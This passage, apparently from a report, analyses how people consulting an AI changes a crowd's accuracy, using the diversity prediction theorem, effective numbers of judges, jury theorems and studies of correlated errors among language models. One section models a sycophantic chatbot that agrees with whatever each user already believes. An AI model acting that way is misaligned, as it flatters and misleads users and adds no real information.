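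At w = 0.5 the multiple in the second case is 3, so the example crowd becomes more accurate only if the AI's estimate lies between 88 and 104. At w = 0.1 the multiple is 19, because people who move so little can hardly overshoot the truth. At w = 1 it is 1, because the crowd's error is then the same as the AI's. If the crowd's mean was initially exactly right, any error by the AI makes it worse, and the crowd's squared error becomes w²g².

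Individuals can gain from a far wider range of AI answers than the crowd can. In the example, the diversity of their estimates falls by 675, so their average squared error also falls unless the crowd's squared error rises by more than 675. On average, people do worse by listening to the AI only if its estimate is below about 43 or above about 149. People who judge an AI by whether it improves their own estimates may therefore be satisfied with one that makes the crowd's average worse.

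The spread of the revised estimates doesn't show which case has occurred, because diversity falls to 225 whether the AI's answer is 80, 100 or 300. Krogh and Vedelsby note that disagreement sets a minimum for the average individual error, since a squared error cannot be negative. It sets no maximum, so estimates that agree closely can still be wrong by any amount.

Adopting the AI's answer outright shifts the crowd's mean as much as compromising does, provided the total movement is equal. If half the people take the AI's 90 and the others ignore it, the mean is again 97. But diversity falls only to 499, and the average individual squared error only to 508, because half the people keep their original estimates. Both calculations assume that how far people move is unrelated to their own estimates. If people with high estimates move further towards the AI's answer than people with low ones,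 the mean will be lower than the formula predicts.

### Individuals can improve while the crowd gets worse

In *Individuals, Crowds, and the Network Dynamics of Belief Accuracy*, Pilgrim and Becker (2024) apply the theorem before and after people influence each other, then subtract the first result from the second. The change in average individual error equals the change in the crowd's error plus the change in diversity. In the example, when the AI's estimate is 80, the crowd's squared error rises by 48 and diversity falls by 675, so the average individual squared error falls by 627.

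They then reanalysed six published experiments in which people revised numerical estimates, most of them after seeing other people's numbers or discussing the question. The diversity of estimates fell in 90 percent of 2,236 trials and rose in 9 percent. When people exchanged numbers as equals or held an open discussion, those who revised their estimates usually improved, even in groups whose average got worse. But in groups where a few central people had outsized influence, the arrangement most like a shared AI, people who revised did no better than chance when the average got worse. In all these experiments the influence came from other people, so the results support the arithmetic but do not show how far people move towards an AI's estimate.

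The same conflict arises without anyone giving bad advice in a simulation from *Incentives, Information, and Emergent Collective Accuracy* (Hong, Page and Riolo, 2012). People in the simulation predicted whether an outcome would be good or bad from a few of its many attributes. Some populations learned alone, while others could copy the methods of members who earned more. Pay was either a fixed amount for each correct prediction or a share of a pot, and the share was larger when few others were right. Copying made the majority less accurate. Populations that learned alone for a share of the pot had the most accurate majorities and the least accurate individuals, because their members had a reason to study attributes that others had neglected.

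### How many independent judges a crowd is worth

The examples so far concern a single question. Over many questions, an AI may be too high on some and too low on others, and we can ask how precise the crowd's average is overall. Suppose each person's error averages zero over the questions and has variance σ², and any two people's errors have correlation r. The variance of the average of n estimates is the sum of n variances and n(n − 1) covariances, each equal to rσ², divided by n². This simplifies to:

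variance of the average = (σ²/n) × [1 + (n − 1)r]

As with majority votes, adding people can't remove the shared part of the variance, which here is rσ². An average of m independent judges of the same quality would have variance σ²/m. Setting this equal to the variance of the crowd's average and solving for m gives the *effective number of judges*, n/(1 + (n − 1)r), which approaches 1/r as n grows.

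| Error correlation (r) | 10 people | 100 people | 1,000 people | 1 million people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 50 | 91 | 100 |
| 0.04 | 7.4 | 20 | 24 | 25 |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

With a correlation of only 0.04, a million people are worth about 25.

In *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, Clemen and Winkler (1985) showed that several sources with correlated errors are equivalent to a smaller number of independent sources, and described the upper limits as "remarkably low". In *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?*, Morrison and Schmittlein (1991) found that, by Clemen and Winkler's formula, one more correlated expert adds "usually very little". If the forecasters' errors are correlated at r = 0.2, an eleventh forecaster adds less than a tenth of an independent one.

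Even the errors in two guesses by the same person are not perfectly correlated. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) cites an experiment in which 428 people each guessed twice. Averaging one person's two guesses was as accurate as averaging guesses from 1.11 different people if the second guess came immediately, and 1.32 if it came three weeks later. The formula gives these numbers for error correlations of about 0.80 and 0.52.

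### When the effective number applies

Diebold, Mora and Shin (2025) prove in *On the Wisdom of Crowds (of Economists)* that the formula doesn't require everyone to be equally accurate or every pair to be equally correlated. If one averages over all possible groups of a given size, the formula is exact for any pattern of variances and correlations, with σ² replaced by the average variance and r by the average covariance divided by that variance. It still requires errors that average zero.

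They applied it to the US Survey of Professional Forecasters, which in recent decades has had about 40 participants at a time. For forecasts of economic growth, r was between 0.80 and 0.84, and for inflation between 0.58 and 0.65. By the formula, 40 forecasters are equivalent to 1.2 independent ones when r = 0.8, and to 1.6 when r = 0.6. Averaging five forecasts of the next quarter's growth reduced the mean squared error by 16 percent, and averaging fifteen reduced it by only slightly more than 18 percent. The data run from 1968 to 2023, so chatbots can't explain correlations this high. Unforeseeable events make all the forecasts wrong in the same direction.

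The r in the formula is the correlation between errors, which is easy to confuse with the correlation between estimates. In *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, Broomell and Budescu cite a study in which 13 managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine forecast how many pages it would sell. Their forecasts had an average correlation of 0.60. Some of that correlation would appear even if their errors were independent, because good forecasts all rise and fall with the true figure.

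The effective number also doesn't give the accuracy of a majority. In the worked example on majority votes, r was about 0.04 and each person was right with probability 0.69. A majority of 25 independent people with that accuracy would be right about 98 percent of the time, but the majority in the example was right only 90 percent of the time.

The average can become more accurate even as the effective number falls, because the formula compares the crowd with independent judges who are as accurate as its members are after consulting the AI. Suppose people's own errors are independent, with a standard deviation of 30, and the AI's errors vary across questions with a standard deviation of 10. Everyone again moves halfway to the AI's answer. Each person's error variance falls from 900 to 250, of which 25 comes from the AI and is common to all, so r is 0.1. Ten people are now equivalent to 5.3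 independent judges, yet the expected squared error of their average falls from 90 to 47.5. Groups of fewer than 27 become more accurate with the AI, and larger groups become less accurate. For a very large crowd, the expected squared error rises from almost zero to about 25.

*Optimal Forecasting Groups* similarly concludes that a small group should consist mostly of the most accurate type of forecaster, while a large group should consist mostly of the type whose members' errors vary together least.

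### A shared bias is separate from lost variance

Everything in the effective-number formula concerns errors that average zero over many questions. People can also share a bias, an error that recurs in the same direction. Page's slides include an equation with both:

expected squared error of the average = bias² + variance/n + ((n − 1)/n) × covariance

Here the bias is the average of everyone's typical error, the variance is averaged over people, and the covariance is averaged over pairs of people. A larger crowd reduces only the variance term. If a million people all tend to guess 20,000 too high but are otherwise independent, their effective number is a million, but their average still tends to be 20,000 too high.

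On a single question, you can't tell a shared bias from covariance between people's errors, because both move the mean estimate away from the truth. But someone who knows that an AI always overstates crowd sizes by a fifth can correct for it. If the AI is as likely to overstate as to understate, users can't correct its errors without already knowing the answer.

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, found both kinds of error in three language models from different companies. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro estimated probabilities for 568 yes-or-no questions whose outcomes were known. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, so by the formula the three count as about 1.2 independent estimates. The correlation somewhat overstates the models' common faults, since an unlikely outcome makes every sensible forecaster miss in the same direction. All three models also overestimated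 the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. The correlation doesn't reflect this bias, because it measures how each model's errors vary around their mean. An average of the three would overestimate by about 11 points, no matter how many times they were asked.

Losing diversity does not in itself make the average less accurate. In the earlier example, if the AI says 104, which is the crowd's own mean, diversity falls by three quarters but the crowd's squared error stays at 16. The average gets worse only if the AI pulls it further from the truth. A study that finds people's estimates becoming more alike after they consult an AI would also need to compare the mean with the correct answer to show that the crowd has become less accurate.

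Evidence from human groups also suggests that shared bias is the more serious problem. *Private Noise and Public Error in Collective Information Acquisition* (2026) describes an experiment in which people made repeated predictions in groups. The best predictor of poor performance was the group's shared bias, measured as the distance between its average first estimate and what the evidence supported. A larger shared bias was associated with larger errors in all three versions of the experiment, even after the analysis controlled for each person's own starting bias and confidence. A larger shared bias also made people give more weight to their peers' estimates when revising their own, but a larger individual starting bias did not.

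## The limit that shared evidence already sets

In the worked example where 30 percent of people follow an AI, the majority's accuracy fell from near certainty to 90 percent. But the example started with people who judged in perfect independence, and no real public has ever done that. It would be fairer to compare the 90 percent with how accurate the majority would have been if the same people had relied on newspapers, textbooks and search results instead. To make that comparison, we need to know how accurate a large crowd can be when its members share their evidence.

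### Votes that respond to evidence, not to the truth

Suppose the wind blows an innocent person's hair to the scene of a crime, and the person has no alibi. Every juror who hears the evidence has good reason to convict, and a thousand more jurors would only enlarge the majority for the wrong verdict. Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, use this case to show that Condorcet's theorem does not account for shared evidence that misleads every juror.

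In Condorcet's model, the truth influences each vote directly, as if every juror had viewed the crime scene from a different angle and come back with a separate piece of evidence. In a real courtroom, the truth influences what evidence turns up, and all the jurors base their votes on that same evidence. It includes everything they might take into account, from witness testimony to the defendant's smile. Jurors may notice different parts of it, but they have no other access to the truth.

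Because the jurors rely on shared evidence, their votes are not independent given the truth alone. Suppose an observer knows that the defendant is guilty and sees the first ten jurors vote to acquit. The observer can infer that the evidence is probably misleading and that the eleventh juror will probably acquit too. If the observer already knows exactly what the evidence is, the first ten votes don't help predict the eleventh, so the votes are independent given the evidence.

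Dietrich and List distinguish the *correct* vote, which matches the truth, from the *ideal* vote, which follows from the best possible interpretation of the evidence. Evidence is misleading when the two differ. They redefine a juror's competence as the probability of casting the ideal vote, and assume this probability is above one half for every possible body of evidence. When the evidence is misleading, most jurors therefore vote incorrectly because they interpret it well.

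The jury's accuracy follows from considering the two cases separately. Let e be the probability that the evidence is not misleading, and let M be the probability, from Condorcet's theorem, that most jurors cast the ideal vote. If the evidence is sound, the majority is right with probability M. If it is misleading, the majority is right only when most jurors misread it, which has probability 1 − M. Overall:

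probability of a correct majority = eM + (1 − e)(1 − M)

As the jury grows, M approaches 1 and the whole expression approaches e. The table shows the effect for p = 0.6.

| | 1 person | 11 people | 101 people | 1,001 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence never misleads | 0.600 | 0.753 | 0.979 | almost 1 |
| Evidence misleads one time in ten | 0.580 | 0.703 | 0.883 | 0.900 |

Adding jurors removes individual mistakes in reading the evidence, but not mistakes in the evidence itself. If the evidence is misleading 10 percent of the time, an infinitely large jury of ordinary people would be right 90 percent of the time, the same as a single perfect interpreter.

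The same limit applies to the confidence a vote can justify. Suppose the defendant is equally likely to be guilty or innocent before the trial, and the evidence points the right way nine times in ten whether or not the defendant is guilty. Even a unanimous "guilty" from ten million jurors then leaves a 10 percent chance that the defendant is innocent, so a court that convicts only above 95 percent certainty could never convict. Dietrich and List also prove that, at p = 0.6, a 60 percent majority in a very large jury justifies as much confidence as a unanimous one, because either result shows only which way the evidence points.

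A similar limit applies to groups of AI systems. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) considers agents that are each right 80 percent of the time. With the correlations it measured between most pairs of open models from different families, a majority vote among infinitely many agents would still be wrong on about 4 to 18 percent of questions, which is 21 to 90 percent of a single agent's error rate.

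The limit would disappear if every new person brought independent evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of doctors who each run their own test for a virus on the same patient. Even then, something in the patient's physiology could make all the tests unreliable. Most political questions are even further from this ideal, because the public cannot produce new evidence about them at will.

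### Why independence and competence pull against each other

The Conditional Jury Theorem rebuilds Condorcet's theorem on the believable assumption of conditional independence. One first chooses which facts to hold fixed. These could be just the correct answer, or they could include the evidence, the room temperature and every other common cause. The theorem assumes that, whatever these facts turn out to be, people are right or wrong independently of each other, and each is right with the same probability, above one half. Condorcet's reasoning then applies to each possible set of facts, so the majority's accuracy approaches 1 in every case, and therefore overall, as the group grows.

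The competence premise is much more demanding here than in Condorcet's version. People must be right more than half the time in every circumstance that could arise, not just on average. The jurors in the hot and cool courtroom don't meet this requirement, because on hot days they are right only half the time.

Dietrich (2008), in *The Premises of Condorcet's Jury Theorem Are Not Simultaneously Justified*, argues that this is the normal situation. People who defend the competence premise usually consider many trials. A judge may go wrong when an innocent defendant shouts "I am guilty" to protect the real murderer, but such trials are rare, so the judge is right more often than not. The defense of independence, however, concerns a single trial. If we hold fixed its evidence, its deliberations and everything else the judges share, nothing remains that could link their votes. Both arguments are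 sound, but they use different probabilities, so they cannot be combined to justify both premises at once.

As we hold more common causes fixed, independence becomes more plausible, but it becomes less plausible that people beat chance in every case. Once we hold all of them fixed, some possible cases will almost inevitably involve misleading evidence, and most people get those wrong. If we hold none of them fixed, it is easy to believe that people are competent on average, but their votes are correlated through whatever they share. In support of average competence, Dietrich adds that anyone who noticed being wrong more often than right could improve by reversing every judgment.

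An observer usually can't tell whether the evidence in a particular case is misleading. If the evidence points strongly to guilt, the observer can predict that most people will vote "guilty". Their competence on this case must then be close to either 1 or 0, and only someone who already knew whether the defendant was guilty could tell which.

### A weaker theorem for real crowds

Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012), in *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises*, respond by weakening the assumption about voters' competence. They call a question easy if people are more likely to be right than wrong given everything they share, and difficult if they are more likely to be wrong. Their theorem, now known as the Competence-Sensitive Jury Theorem, keeps conditional independence but allows difficult questions. It requires only that competence be 0.6 at least as often as 0.4, 0.8 at least as often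 as 0.2, and so on for every pair that sums to 1.

Under these premises, larger crowds are still at least as accurate as smaller ones, but they do not become infallible. As with Dietrich and List's jury, a very large crowd is almost certain to be right on every easy question and wrong on every difficult one. Its accuracy therefore approaches the proportion of easy questions, plus half the proportion on which people do exactly as well as a coin toss.

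One of Dietrich and Spiekermann's examples has six levels of competence:

| Competence | 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of questions | 10% | 20% | 35% | 20% | 10% | 5% |

The average person is right 57 percent of the time. A very large crowd is right on the easy questions, which are 65 percent of the total. If people's errors were fully independent, a very large crowd with the same average accuracy would almost always be right.

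Larger crowds can do worse if the balance between high and low competence fails. In another of their examples, people are right with probability 0.99 on half of all questions and 0.49 on the rest. An individual is right 74 percent of the time, but a very large crowd is right only 50 percent of the time, because it is almost certain to be wrong on the questions where each person is slightly more likely to be wrong than right. The worked example with AI has the same imbalance. Competence fell to 0.42 when the AI was wrong, and nothing balanced this, so the crowd's accuracy peaked at 33 people and then fell.

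Under Condorcet's theorem, a big enough electorate needs neither education nor debate to be accurate. In Dietrich and Spiekermann's version, the proportion of easy questions limits how accurate even the largest crowd can be, so making difficult questions easier raises the limit. They argue that debate among voters can do this without harming conditional independence, because whatever the voters learn in common becomes part of the circumstances we hold fixed. The same reasoning applies to an AI that many people consult. Once we also hold its verdict fixed, people's errors are conditionally independent again, and the AI's effect on the crowd's accuracy depends on which questions it makes easier and which it makes harder.

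### A public that was already wrong together

Large groups of people sometimes share errors that no AI gave them. In 2017 Gapminder, a Swedish foundation that promotes knowledge of global statistics, gave about 12,000 people in 14 rich countries a 12-question quiz on the state of the world. Each question had three options, so random guessing would give 4 correct answers on average. The respondents averaged 2.2, and only 10 percent of them did better than chance. Fifteen percent got every question wrong, while fewer than 1 percent would have done so by guessing randomly.

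On a typical question, then, about 18 percent of people chose the right answer, and at least one wrong answer must have been more than twice as popular, so asking more people would not have helped. These results show that a crowd without a chatbot can fall far short of Condorcet's ideal. They don't show how often the public is misled in general, because Gapminder left out a thirteenth question, about climate experts' forecasts, that 87 percent got right.

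Suppose a very large public faces 100 questions. Public evidence is clear on 90 of them, and each person judging alone has a 0.6 probability of being right. The evidence is misleading on the other 10, where each person's probability of being right is 0.4. Without an AI, the majority is wrong on those 10. Now suppose 30 percent of people defer to an AI that is wrong on 8 questions, including 6 of the 10 with misleading evidence.

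| Public evidence | AI's verdict | Number of questions | People who are right without the AI | People who are right with the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | Right | 88 | 60% | 72% |
| Clear | Wrong | 2 | 60% | 42% |
| Misleading | Right | 4 | 40% | 58% |
| Misleading | Wrong | 6 | 40% | 28% |

The majority is now wrong on eight questions instead of ten, because the AI has corrected four old errors and caused two new ones. On the six questions that both the public and the AI get wrong, the mistaken majority grows from 60 to 72 percent.

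New errors and corrections both begin once the deference rate d exceeds one sixth. Above that rate, a wrong verdict makes the majority wrong on a clear question, as before, and a right verdict makes the majority right on a misleading one, because d + (1 − d) × 0.4 is then above one half.

A perfectly independent crowd with the same average competence, 0.58, would get almost all 100 questions right. The crowd that uses the AI gets 8 wrong, but that is 2 fewer than the public got wrong before anyone consulted an AI, and the public was already making six of those eight errors. Whether the AI appears to harm or help the crowd therefore depends on the baseline. The average person gains by either standard, going from 58 to about 68 correct answers.

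When deference is high enough for the majority to follow the AI on every question, the crowd becomes more accurate only if the AI errs less often than public evidence misleads. If the AI were wrong on 15 questions, the majority would also be wrong on 15, up from 10.

### Where the AI's errors fall

In that example, the majority ends up wrong on 8 questions, no matter how many of the AI's errors the public was already making. The overlap determines only how many of the 8 errors are new. With no overlap, the AI would correct all 10 old errors and cause 8 new ones.

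The overlap affects the total when an AI can tip the majority on one type of question but not the other. The next table keeps the deference rate at 0.3 and varies people's competence. In each case, the public alone is wrong on 10 questions and the AI on 8.

| Competence on clear questions | Competence on misleading questions | Majority's errors with no overlap | With an overlap of 6 | With an overlap of 8 |
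|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 18 | 12 | 10 |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 0 | 6 | 8 |

When competence on misleading questions is only 0.2, a correct verdict from the AI raises the proportion of people with the right answer to 44 percent, still short of a majority. The AI therefore cannot correct the majority's errors but can add new ones, so the majority is wrong whenever the public evidence or the AI is wrong. In this case, an AI that repeats the public's mistakes does the least harm, because the majority would have made those mistakes anyway.

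When competence on clear questions is 0.8, by contrast, a wrong AI verdict still leaves 56 percent of people with the right answer. The AI therefore adds no new majority errors, and it can still correct the majority on misleading questions. The majority is wrong only when both the public evidence and the AI are wrong. If they were never wrong on the same question, this crowd would be right on all 100.

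The size of the overlap in practice depends partly on what evidence the AI uses. In Dietrich and List's terms, an AI that had only the public evidence and interpreted it perfectly would be wrong on exactly the questions where that evidence misleads. It would keep individuals from misreading the evidence, but it could not correct any of a very large crowd's errors. To correct those, it would need evidence that most people lack.

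Chatbots that search the web take much of their evidence from public sources. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) put 2,100 questions about same-day BBC reporting to six commercial chatbots that search for material and compose answers from it. A mistake in a source can pass into such an answer. Grok's mistake about the Boston footage probably started this way, with an unapproved draft note on X. But an error in a public source is not necessarily one the public already shared. Few people would have read that draft if Grok had not repeated its claim, so the error was new to most of those who believed Grok.

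### Could people check the old sources against each other?

Someone might object that the 100-question example makes the old sources look too much like a single AI, because a public with many newspapers, textbooks and websites can compare them. Suppose three newspapers are each wrong on 10 percent of questions, independently of each other. A reader who checks all three and accepts the majority answer will be wrong on only 2.8 percent. An AI that is wrong on 8 percent would be more accurate than each newspaper but less accurate than this reader. Even if nobody compares newspapers, people who rely on different ones can outvote each other's errors, as the followers of separate AIs did in the earlier example.

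Some evidence suggests that AI answers give people a narrower range of claims to compare than web search does. *What and Whose Knowledge?* (2025) measured the variety of factual claims in language models' answers. That variety has generally increased over time, but every system tested still produced less than a simple baseline built from traditional web search. This is only indirect evidence about accuracy, since false claims also add variety.

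Fact-checkers could establish that Grok was wrong about the Boston footage because they had several sources. Such sources remain available after an AI answers a question, so people who doubt its answer can still look elsewhere. This protection weakens if people stop looking, or if the other sources disappear for lack of readers.

People who switch to one AI lose protection against error only to the extent that their old sources made different mistakes. If three newspapers print the same mistaken agency report, a reader can't find the mistake by comparing them. Dietrich and Spiekermann imagine a government that asks its economic advisers in late 2007 whether a recession is coming. The advisers answer separately and in confidence, so they can't influence each other, but they all rely on similar assumptions about risk and on the same figures, which make the banks look healthier than they are.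 In reality, very few economists foresaw that the banking crisis would lead to a major recession in 2009.

Gapminder's respondents had even more varied sources. They lived in 14 countries, from Hungary to South Korea, with different languages and news media, yet on average they did worse than chance. An AI can help most on questions like these, where many separate sources have left people with the same wrong answer. When Gapminder tested several chatbots in early 2025, they far outperformed people but still repeated some misconceptions, according to WAB's teaching guide *Factfulness, Inquiry & Global Ignorance*.

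## How alike the answers are across users and across models

The calculations so far assume that everyone who defers to an AI gets the same verdict from it, and they don't specify how often AIs from different companies make the same mistakes. Researchers have measured both kinds of agreement, mostly by asking models benchmark questions and less often by using chatbots as the public does.

### One model, many users

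Variation in an AI's answers can protect the majority from its errors, but only if enough users get the right answer to questions that the AI usually gets wrong. In the worked example, 30 percent of people defer to the AI, and those who judge alone and answer correctly make up 42 percent of the public. The majority stays right if more than about 27 percent of those who defer get a correct reply, because 0.42 + 0.3 × 0.27 is just over one half. If the share is smaller, the AI tips the majority to the wrong answer even though it gives some users the right one.

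Recent models' answers vary little when a question is repeated word for word. *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild* (2026) put 270 questions about computer security and privacy to five models, ten times each. GPT 5.5 answered 97.0 percent of them consistently, Gemini 3.1 94.4 percent and Claude 4.7 92.2 percent. Some replies still contradicted each other. Claude 4.7 wrote in one that HTTPS, the protocol behind a browser's padlock, guarantees two things, and in another that it guarantees only one. Small models are much less consistent. In *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025), Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues found that models with 2 to 8 billion parameters typically answered only 50 to 80 percent of multiple-choice questions consistently over ten repetitions.

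Some of this variation comes from a setting called temperature, which controls how much chance enters a model's choice of words. Raising it changes the wording more than the answer. In *Consensus is Not Verification*, Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) raised it from 0.7 to 1.0 in five open models, and the most common answer changed in only 2.9 percent of cases. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* measured the *latent* correlation between errors when one model votes repeatedly on the same items. This measure treats each yes-or-no vote as a hidden score above or below a cut-off and estimates how closely the scores match. The median correlation was 1.00 and the mean 0.84, and a majority vote over three runs was hardly better than a single run.

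Users word the same question differently, and rewording has a larger effect. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models several versions of each question, checked that the versions meant the same thing, and removed randomness from the models' output. Average accuracy usually moved by less than five percentage points, but results on individual questions were much less stable. GPT-4.1 received conflicting grades for different wordings on 30 percent of questions in a set of short factual questions, and on 21 percent in a set about common misconceptions. The right answers it lost under one wording roughly balanced those it gained under another.

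These percentages overstate how often users would get opposite verdicts. "Not attempted" was one of the grades, so a model that declines to answer one wording and answers another wrongly counts as inconsistent. One small model was right on about 1 percent of the short factual questions, yet had conflicting grades on 47 percent of them. A single different answer among several wordings is also enough to create a conflict, whereas the majority in the worked example is right only if more than a quarter of those who defer get correct replies. The tested models are also older than those now in use, and the larger ones were more consistent. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) found that models gave the same answer to all six wordings of a multiple-choice question about 70 to 85 percent of the time.

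Answers also vary by language. *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs* (2026) compared four models' factual answers across languages and described them as "systematically unstable". This could make German and Bulgarian users err on different questions, but it would not make errors differ among people who share a language.

Personalization, in which a chatbot draws on a user's earlier conversations, could make answers differ more between users, but the available evidence suggests that it also makes users less accurate. *When Personalization Misleads* (2026) simulated users with small language models and had larger models teach them facts they did not know. Those whose teacher also drew on a personal history ended up 10.5 percent less accurate on average than those with a standard teacher. Errors that depend on each person's history may partly cancel across a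 population, which would protect the accuracy of the majority's answer even though individuals were worse informed. The experiment involved no human users and did not test whether the errors cancel.

### When the AI repeats what people already think

Answers also differ between users when a model agrees with whatever each user seems to believe, a tendency known as *sycophancy*. If one person asks a sycophantic chatbot to confirm that the Boston footage is old, and another asks it to confirm that the footage is new, it agrees with both. Neither learns anything about the footage's date because each reply depends on what the user already thought, so a user who treats the reply as a second opinion counts their own opinion twice.

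To see how this affects a majority, suppose the AI in the worked example switches to the user's view half the time when its verdict differs from theirs. The table gives the share of the public that ends up right in the two cases where an AI that never switched would change the majority.

| | No AI | Steady AI | Sycophantic AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| People are right with probability 0.6, and the AI's own verdict is wrong | 60% | 42% | 51% |
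| People are right with probability 0.4, and the AI's own verdict is right | 40% | 58% | 49% |

In both rows, sycophancy returns the majority to the side it would have taken without an AI, which prevents the AI from either spreading a new error or correcting an old one. The average person also gains less. If the AI's own verdict is right 90 percent of the time, individual accuracy on questions where p = 0.6 rises from 60 percent to 64.5 percent with a sycophantic AI, compared with 69 percent with a steady one.

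Sycophancy therefore preserves whatever independence people's opinions had before they consulted the AI. A sycophantic AI repeats users' opinions back to them, whether they formed those opinions separately or took them from the same party or newspaper. Users would receive a variety of answers in either case, so counting the different answers cannot establish that the AI has added independent information.

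### Agreement where there is no right answer

Models may agree on a factual question simply because the answer is true, but that can't explain similar answers to requests with no single correct answer. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 answers from each of 25 models to each of 100 such requests, including "Write a metaphor about time". They converted the answers into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and measured how close those lists were, on a scale where 1 means identical. When they compared one model's answers to the same request, the average similarity was above 0.8 in 79 percent of cases. The average between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82.

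Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that a similarity score of 0.8 means little without a suitable comparison. Jiang and colleagues used pairs of answers to unrelated requests as their baseline, and such answers have little in common. When Schaeffer and colleagues compared answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, 20 to 32 percent of pairs still scored above 0.8 because they shared a subject and a style. Jiang and colleagues' pairs scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some excess similarity remains. Neither team collected human answers to the same requests, so this work doesn't show whether people's answers would be more varied.

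In the replication, most answers still shared one idea. Of 750 metaphors about time from 15 newer models, 80.5 percent compared time to a river.

Denisov-Blanch and colleagues showed models 10,000 strings of random characters and required them to choose A, B, C or D after each. Some pairs of models matched more often than chance, with agreement as high as 0.35 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The measure adjusts for how often each model picks each letter, so a shared preference for B would not explain the result. Different models apparently respond to the same meaningless details in similar ways, so they may make the same guess on a question that none of them can answer.

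### Different models, the same mistakes

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often models make the same mistakes, using answers from two public leaderboards. One covered 349 models and 12,032 multiple-choice questions, and the other covered 71 models and 14,042 questions. For every pair of models, they counted how often both chose the same wrong option on the questions both got wrong. They excluded correct answers so that two accurate models wouldn't look alike merely because both were often right.

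| Leaderboard | Same wrong answer when both err | Expected if wrong answers were random |
|---|---|---|
| 349 models | 42% | 13% |
| 71 models | 60% | 33% |

More accurate models agreed more on their errors. On the smaller leaderboard, agreement was about 5 points higher when either model's accuracy was one standard deviation higher, but only 2 points higher when the two models had the same developer. On the larger one, a shared developer or architecture mattered more than accuracy. A Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong option on 99.9 percent of the questions that both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two.

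Random guessing is a weak baseline, because some wrong options are far more tempting than others and would attract people too. Faulty answer keys also inflate the agreement figures. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined seven questions on which at least 36 of 37 models chose the same supposedly wrong answer. In six, the key was mistaken or more than one option was correct. As models improve, faulty questions make up a growing share of their apparent errors, which may explain part of the link between accuracy and agreement.

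Kim and colleagues' 60 percent measures how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong, not how often both are wrong. On a yes-or-no question, two wrong answers always match, so the figure would be 100 percent even if the models' errors were independent. The measure matters when a question has several options, because models that choose different wrong answers split the mistaken vote, making it easier for the right answer to get the most votes.

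An October 2026 test found even more convergence. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, gave 15 models without web access 305 expert-checked multiple-choice questions with four options each. Models that failed a question picked the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. The models grouped more by ability than by company. For instance, Claude Opus 4.5 answered more like Gemini 3.1 Pro than like Claude Sonnet 4.5.

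There were only five questions that all 15 models got wrong, and some of those were unfair. One depended on a document that the models had not received. On two others, the correct option was "both" or "none", and the models tended to choose a more concrete option.

### What a panel of models is worth

If models shared few errors, a vote among them would be much more accurate than any one model. Kohli tested this with nine models from seven families in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026). The models had to decide how two sentences relate, for example whether one follows from the other or contradicts it. One hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli treated their most common label as correct.

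On the main set of 1,000 items, the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. The nine models were therefore equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges by the effective-number formula, and adding more models with the same average correlation could not raise that figure above 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 items, but fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. They gave a unanimous answer on 319 items, and 9 percent of those answers were wrong. Accounting for item difficulty explained only a small part of the models' shortfall from an independent panel.

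People were less alike than the models on the same material. Kohli's effective numbers for human annotators were 4.0 to 5.8 across three sets of items, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the models. The comparison favours people somewhat, because the annotators' own majority defined the correct label.

*Wisdom from Diversity* (Abels and Lenaerts, 2025) compared people and models on a task with known correct answers. They judged whether news headlines were genuine or had been altered by swapping groups, such as "men" for "women". Yule's Q, a measure of shared errors that is 0 for independence and 1 for the strongest association, averaged 0.855 between models and 0.387 between people. At 0.855, the odds of one judge being wrong are about 13 times as high when the other is wrong as when the other is right, compared with a little over twice as high at 0.387.

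Averaging helped people more than models. It raised accuracy from 55 percent for individual people to 61 percent for groups of eight, and from 61 percent for individual models to 65 percent for groups of eight. Groups that mixed people with high-scoring models did better than either, reaching 68 percent with a simple average and 81 percent with weights that depended on the type of headline.

Other tests of voting among models have given less consistent results. In Denisov-Blanch and colleagues' experiments on four sets of yes-or-no questions, pooling 125 answers from five models was not reliably more accurate than asking once. Voting did help in the Colombian law test, where the 15-model vote scored 0.843, compared with about 0.75 for the average model, and beat 11 of the 15 models. Manrique and colleagues emphasize that the vote scored below the best model's 0.905, but to get that score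 a user would need to know in advance which model was best. On 98.4 percent of the questions, at least one model was right, but a user who sees 15 answers cannot tell which model that is.

*SynthAVE* (2026) found a clearer benefit from using a panel of 21 AI judges to label products for online shops. Their votes were equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes, but the panel still outperformed every individual judge. Errors had a correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families, so adding a new family to the panel helped more than adding a new prompt for a family already on it.

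### Forecasts that share an outcome

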